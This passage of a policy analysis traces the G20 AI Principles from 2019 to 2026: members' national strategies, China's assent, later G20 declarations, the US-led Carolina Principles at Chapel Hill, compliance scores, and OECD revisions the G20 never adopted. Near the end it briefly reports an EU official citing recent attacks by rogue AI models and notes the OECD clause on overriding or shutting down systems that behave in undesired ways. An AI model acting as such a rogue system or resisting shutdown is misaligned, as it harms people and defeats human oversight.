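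The six governments that accepted the same text in 2019 have since divided between two organisations, WAICO and GPAI. China, Russia, Indonesia and South Africa are on SESEC's list of WAICO members, while India and Saudi Arabia are not. India belongs to GPAI and was chairing it when GPAI joined forces with the OECD, and Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026, according to the OECD. Membership of one organisation does not rule out membership of the other, since Brazil belongs to both.

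### The other five governments

National documents from the other five are mostly similar to the G20 AI Principles, but there is little sign that governments derived them from the G20 text.

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published a discussion paper on a national AI strategy in June 2018, a year before Tsukuba. It covered bias, ethics and privacy, but concentrated on using AI in agriculture, health and education. The OECD judged in 2020 that the strategy aligned strongly with many aspects of the G20 AI Principles. The strategy came first, so this alignment did not result from India's acceptance of the Principles.

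In 2020 Indonesia's government was finalising a strategy that based AI ethics on Pancasila, the national ideology. The OECD summarised the relevant ideas as social justice, citizen protection, humanity and "the pursuit of democratic approaches". Much of this would fit under principle 1.2, but Indonesia took it from its own political tradition.

**Russia.** President Putin approved a national AI strategy in October 2019, four months after the Osaka summit. Its basic principles include the protection of human rights, security and transparency, which echo the G20 text, and "technological sovereignty", which has no counterpart there. Russia answered the G20 survey in 2020.

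**Saudi Arabia** has the strongest formal link, as an Adherent to the OECD Recommendation. Its data and AI authority, SDAIA, has issued guidelines on generative AI for the public and for government bodies, as well as guidelines on deepfakes. Saudi Gazette presented the country's adherence as a result of this work.

South Africa has the weakest recorded link to the principles. The OECD had no information on South African policies for its 2020 report, so the report gives no example of the country acting on the principles in the first year.

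### What China's assent was worth

On the more hopeful reading of China's acceptance of the G20 text, governments that share a vocabulary have a starting point for negotiation, and their critics have a standard to cite. Agence Europe's *G20 countries support digital framework focused on people* took this view in June 2019, reporting that the principles had achieved "relative consensus" and opened the way to international cooperation. The comparison with China's own texts gives this reading some support, since Chinese and Western officials can discuss traceability, bias or explainability without first having to agree that these matter. The OECD also included China's 2019 principles in its report to the G20 and found that they "span" all five G20 principles for AI actors.

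China's support for the G20 principles gives its critics limited help. If police in a Chinese city used software that marked people as suspicious partly because of their ethnicity, a critic could cite principle 1.2, which covers human rights and non-discrimination and which China supported. China's 2023 initiative would serve the critic better, because it expressly opposes bias based on ethnicity. The police could reply that the software protects "societal security", which China's own principles place beside human rights. No G20 body could decide who was right. The critic could still quote the principles and perhaps embarrass the government at an international meeting.

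Sceptics would say that China gave up nothing by assenting, because each government reads the terms in its own way. The record since 2019 mostly supports this view. China accepted "democratic values" and then left the phrase out of its national principles. It could have adhered to the OECD Recommendation at any time in the past seven years but apparently has not. The overlap on safety and fairness is real, but China had probably reached those positions already, in which case the G20 only recorded existing agreement.

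China's negotiators resisted saying that the principles were "based on" the OECD's work. They would have had no reason to do so if the text had meant nothing to China, so their resistance is some evidence against the sceptical reading. But the objection concerned the OECD's authority, and there is no public record of a similar dispute over "democratic values" or human rights. China may have cared more about who could claim to have written the principles than about what they said, which would also help to explain why it later founded an organisation of its own.

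## What the principles have changed since 2019

G20 ministers and leaders have referred to the AI principles several times since Osaka without amending them. Their support was strongest in 2020 and 2021, when they promised to put the principles into practice, and weakest in September 2026, when ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, only acknowledged them as earlier work.

### From Riyadh to Johannesburg

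The most direct promise is in G20 (2020), the declaration that digital ministers agreed under Saudi Arabia's presidency on 22 July 2020. The ministers "each commit to advance" the principles "in accordance with national priorities", so each government could still decide how far to go. They also expressed support for both sections of the annex, including the recommendations to governments, which the G20 had only taken note of at Tsukuba thirteen months earlier.

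The ministers attached a list of policy types, based on the OECD's survey of members that year. Under transparency, for example, they listed government directives on automated decisions. They added that listing a policy did not mean they endorsed it, and that few of the policies were old enough to evaluate. The OECD was more hopeful in its background report, where it described a "critical window" for steering AI while governments were still experimenting.

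Italy's presidency in 2021 focused on small firms. In Trieste, digital ministers added an annex to their declaration with examples of how to help these firms adopt AI (G20, 2021). In Rome that October, the leaders promised to "advance the implementation" of the principles while considering small firms' needs, which went further than Osaka, where they had only welcomed the principles.

In paragraph 61 of their 2023 New Delhi declaration, G20 leaders reaffirmed their commitment to the principles and favoured a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. *G20 and Artificial Intelligence*, a collection by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, lists the declaration beside the 2019 text.

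The United States boycotted the next reaffirmation, at Johannesburg in November 2025 (South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), *The US G20 Presidency*). Argentina had reservations, according to the *Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report* (2026) from South Africa's Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ). The remaining leaders wrote in their declaration that they "reaffirm the G20 AI principles" (G20, 2025). They also listed subjects that governments must address, including human rights, explainability, bias and human oversight. Two months earlier in Cape Town, the chair of a G20 task force had used a weaker verb than "reaffirm" in *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025).

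| Year | Who agreed or issued the text | Wording on the principles |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ministers, Tsukuba | "Supports" Section 1, "takes note of" Section 2 |
| 2019 | Leaders, Osaka | "Welcome" |
| 2020 | Digital ministers, Saudi presidency | "Support" both sections; "each commit to advance" them |
| 2021 | Digital ministers, Trieste | "Guided by" |
| 2021 | Leaders, Rome | "Will advance the implementation of" |
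| 2023 | Leaders, New Delhi | "Reaffirm our commitment to" |
| 2025 | Task force chair, Cape Town | "Acknowledged" |
| 2025 | Leaders, Johannesburg, without the United States | "Reaffirm" |
| 2026 | Ministers, Chapel Hill | "Acknowledge" |

### Chapel Hill and the Carolina Principles

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and hosted an Innovation Ministerial in Chapel Hill on 1 and 2 September. The ministers agreed two texts, which mention the 2019 principles in only one sentence, in a passage about AI in public services in the G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement. There the ministers "acknowledge the G20's previous work on AI", including the principles, but do not reaffirm the principles or promise to advance them.

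The G20's other text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, lists 24 aims that follow a technology from research through testing to widespread use. It covers emerging technologies and never names AI. Governments aim to apply each sector's existing rules where appropriate, and to keep new regulation for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. They also aim to consider the "opportunity cost" of adopting a technology late or not at all. In both texts, the ministers call on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", while allowing for international discussions.

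IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave commercial drones as a case that needs new rules, because existing aviation rules do not suit large-scale drone delivery. Credit scoring probably would not count as such a case. A government following the Carolina Principles would first check whether its banking, consumer and data laws already protected the refused loan applicant, and would legislate only for what they missed. In a country with strong data protection law, she would lose nothing. Elsewhere, her government could treat the lack of an explanation as a gap and fill it, but the Carolina Principles do not list an explanation among the things she should expect.

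Much of this is compatible with the 2019 text, since Section 2 already covered research funding, infrastructure, training, controlled testing and regulatory review. The 2026 ministers kept the words "trustworthy" and "human-centric". Even the preference for existing law has precedents in the OECD's preamble and the international unions' 2019 comments, though the unions presumably wanted to protect workers rather than limit new regulation.

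The larger change is what the ministers left out. The Carolina Principles have no equivalent of the five principles for AI actors that began the 2019 text. They have no provision on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, letting them challenge its decisions, or holding its operators accountable. Both texts mention "fundamental freedoms", but the Carolina Principles do not mention human rights, democratic values or labour rights, and do not contain the word "safety". They also do not name the OECD, which the G20 listed first among the forums for cooperation in 2019.

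Sovereignty, by contrast, was absent from the 2019 annex but appeared in China's own AI texts. So on this point, China got more of what it wanted from an American proposal than from the OECD's wording.

### The American case and its critics

The United States argues that heavy or outdated regulation delays useful technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the ministers' statement would give entrepreneurs "the confidence to invest in their ideas", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Kratsios said that countries with any legal system could use the Carolina Principles. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters at the meeting that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm", not hypothetical harm, according to *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*,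 a Bloomberg report in The Star.

A good argument for starting with existing regulators is that they know their sectors and already have enforcement powers. A banking supervisor is likely to understand lending better than a new AI agency would. The approach works less well for general-purpose AI models, which people can use in any sector. If a model helps criminals break into computer systems, no single industry's regulator is clearly responsible for the company that built it. The Carolina Principles would allow a new rule in that case, but each government decides what counts as novel, so a government that wants no new rules can always decide that no case is novel.

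Canada had signalled before the meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks after the meeting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation. He is working with the G7 on this, according to the headline of BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Canada would not need China's or Russia's agreement in the G7.

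The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen told Bloomberg that AI was creating new threats, including recent attacks by rogue AI models, and that governments should prepare for them together. She added that agreement among so many countries was "not easy". She also played down the differences between Europe and the United States, saying that American courts end up policing technology companies anyway (Digital Journal, *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules*, 2026) and that state laws are leading to the same protections (Stan, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, 2026). If she is right, a G20 text against new regulation will change less than its supporters hope.

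A White House official said beforehand that the United States would press members not to set up new bodies to govern AI. Bloomberg reported that the Carolina Principles include this request, but the published text does not, so a member can create an AI regulator or join a new safety organisation without contradicting it. Negotiators may have removed the request to win agreement, or the reporters may have relied on an earlier draft.

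It is also unclear exactly who agreed. Lutnick spoke of "all 20 countries", and Bloomberg counted China and Russia among them. But the ministers describe themselves only as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", and according to SAIIA, the United States had changed the line-up for its presidency. The group may therefore differ slightly from the one that accepted the principles in 2019.

G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) previews the summit. The United States plans to present the Carolina Principles there for formal adoption. The leaders could also reaffirm the 2019 principles, acknowledge them as their ministers did, or not mention them.

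### Scores and policy counts

The leaders' promise at Osaka of a human-centred approach to AI is number 2019-22 on Warren's list of commitments. The main study of how well members kept their Osaka promises, *2019 G20 Osaka Summit Final Compliance Report* (Lopez and Popova 2020), did not score it. The study, a joint project of the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto and a Russian state academy, assessed only 19 commitments, including the endorsement of the infrastructure principles, which scored 93%.

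The same two institutions did score the leaders' promise in Rome to implement the AI principles. Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov (2022), in *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report*, covered the actions of all 20 members between 1 November 2021 and 14 October 2022. Analysts looked for "strong" actions, such as spending money, changing laws or building institutions, in the five areas of Section 2. A member scored:

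- +1 for strong action in all five areas, some of it aimed at small firms
- 0 for strong action in at least one area
- −1 for no strong action

Ten members received the full score of +1: Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Nine scored 0, including Canada, Germany, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and South Africa scored −1. The average was +0.45, which the researchers convert to 73% using the formula 50 × (score + 1). Because this formula turns a 0 into 50%, the 73% does not mean that governments had carried out about three-quarters of the principles.

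The score is also a poor guide to whether AI actors follow the principles that apply to them, because the analysts assessed only Section 2. They measured investment, infrastructure, regulation, training and cooperation, but did not check whether banks explained their decisions or police forces tested software for bias. China could therefore receive the maximum score regardless of its human rights record.

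The analysts also did not ask whether a government had acted because of the Rome promise. Their evidence for Argentina includes technology grants dated 1 November 2021, the first day of the monitoring period. Argentina had almost certainly planned those grants before the leaders met.

Two years later, the G20 Research Group gave all 20 members a score of 100% for keeping a promise made in New Delhi to promote international cooperation and further discussions on governing AI. That promise is far easier to keep, since a government can do much of what it requires by attending meetings.

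The OECD's evidence is broader but has a similar weakness, because governments choose and describe their own policies. In January 2024, only about 170 of the 1,020 entries in its database came from governments that had not adhered to the Recommendation. Those governments then included all six countries the G20 had added in 2019. The OECD therefore has the least evidence on the countries where the G20 text could have made the most difference.

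Better evidence may not come soon. In its assessment of the Johannesburg summit, the G20 Research Group (2025) noted that very few of that year's commitments included a duty to monitor or report. It expected members to deliver little, partly because the United States had complied with only 27% of the priority commitments assessed from the previous summit.

### Why influence is hard to show

Even a complete record of national policies would not show which ones governments adopted because of the G20. Much of the language in later laws and treaties resembles the OECD's. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system in almost the same terms as the OECD, and so does the Council of Europe's AI convention of the same year. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore agreed to consider international principles on explainability, transparency,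 fairness and "human-centred values". None of the three belongs to the G20, but all have adhered to the OECD Recommendation, so the OECD is the more likely influence.

Other words have several possible origins. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. "Trustworthy" was a central term for the OECD and the G20, but an EU expert group had already used it in the title of its ethics guidelines in April 2019. Diplomats could have taken the word from any of these sources or from each other.

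Documents that cite the G20 version tend to come from the G20 itself or from people who study it. The chair's statement from Cape Town acknowledges "the G20 AI Principles adopted in 2019" alongside other instruments, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Dawe and colleagues used Section 2 as their scoring checklist. These citations show that officials and researchers remember the text, but neither document is evidence that it changed a law.

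Many governments would probably have acted anyway, as India had done before Tsukuba. Later, the spread of chatbots gave every government a reason to think about AI rules. A stronger test would be to compare the six newcomers with similar countries outside the G20, such as Indonesia with Malaysia, to see whether the newcomers adopted rules on explanation or bias sooner. Even this would be difficult, because the countries differ in many other ways.

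One easily traced effect of the G20 text was to give the OECD a reason to ask non-member governments what they were doing about AI, and Russia was among those that replied.

### Revisions the G20 did not adopt

The OECD has changed its own text twice since Osaka. In November 2023 it revised the definition of an AI system so that humans no longer have to define the system's objectives, which can be "explicit or implicit". Under the new definition, a system "infers" from its input how to produce outputs, which can include "content". This makes it much clearer that the definition covers a chatbot that writes an essay.

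In May 2024 the OECD revised the principles themselves. Besides the clause on misinformation and the new heading for principle 1.2, the main changes were:

- **Human intervention.** People should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.
- **Misuse.** The safeguards in principle 1.2 should also address uses outside a system's intended purpose, whether or not the misuse is deliberate.
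- **Transparency.** AI actors should give information about what their systems can and cannot do.
- **Accountability.** Traceability and risk management moved to principle 1.5, and AI actors should cooperate with their suppliers and users to manage risks.
- **Government policy.** Governments should work together so that their different rules for AI are compatible.

The G20 has not added any of these to its principles, though some of the same subjects have come up in its meetings. For example, some members attended a workshop on deepfakes under South Africa's presidency, and the leaders at Johannesburg listed human oversight among the matters to address. Those leaders reaffirmed the principles without updating them, and the ministers at Chapel Hill did not mention the OECD's revisions.

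The lack of an update causes practical problems. Anyone who wants to apply the G20 text has to borrow a definition of AI, as Dawe and colleagues did in 2022, and now has two OECD versions to choose from. The clause on overriding or shutting down systems would be relevant to the rogue models that worried Virkkunen, but it appears only in the OECD's version. Saudi Arabia has accepted that version as an Adherent, but the other five newcomers apparently have not, so the vocabulary that G20 members once shared has begun to diverge.

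But reopening the text would have put the rest of it at risk. Because changes require consensus, any member could have demanded the removal of "democratic values" or human rights in exchange for accepting a new clause on safety. That risk looks considerable after Chapel Hill, where ministers agreed new principles without either phrase.
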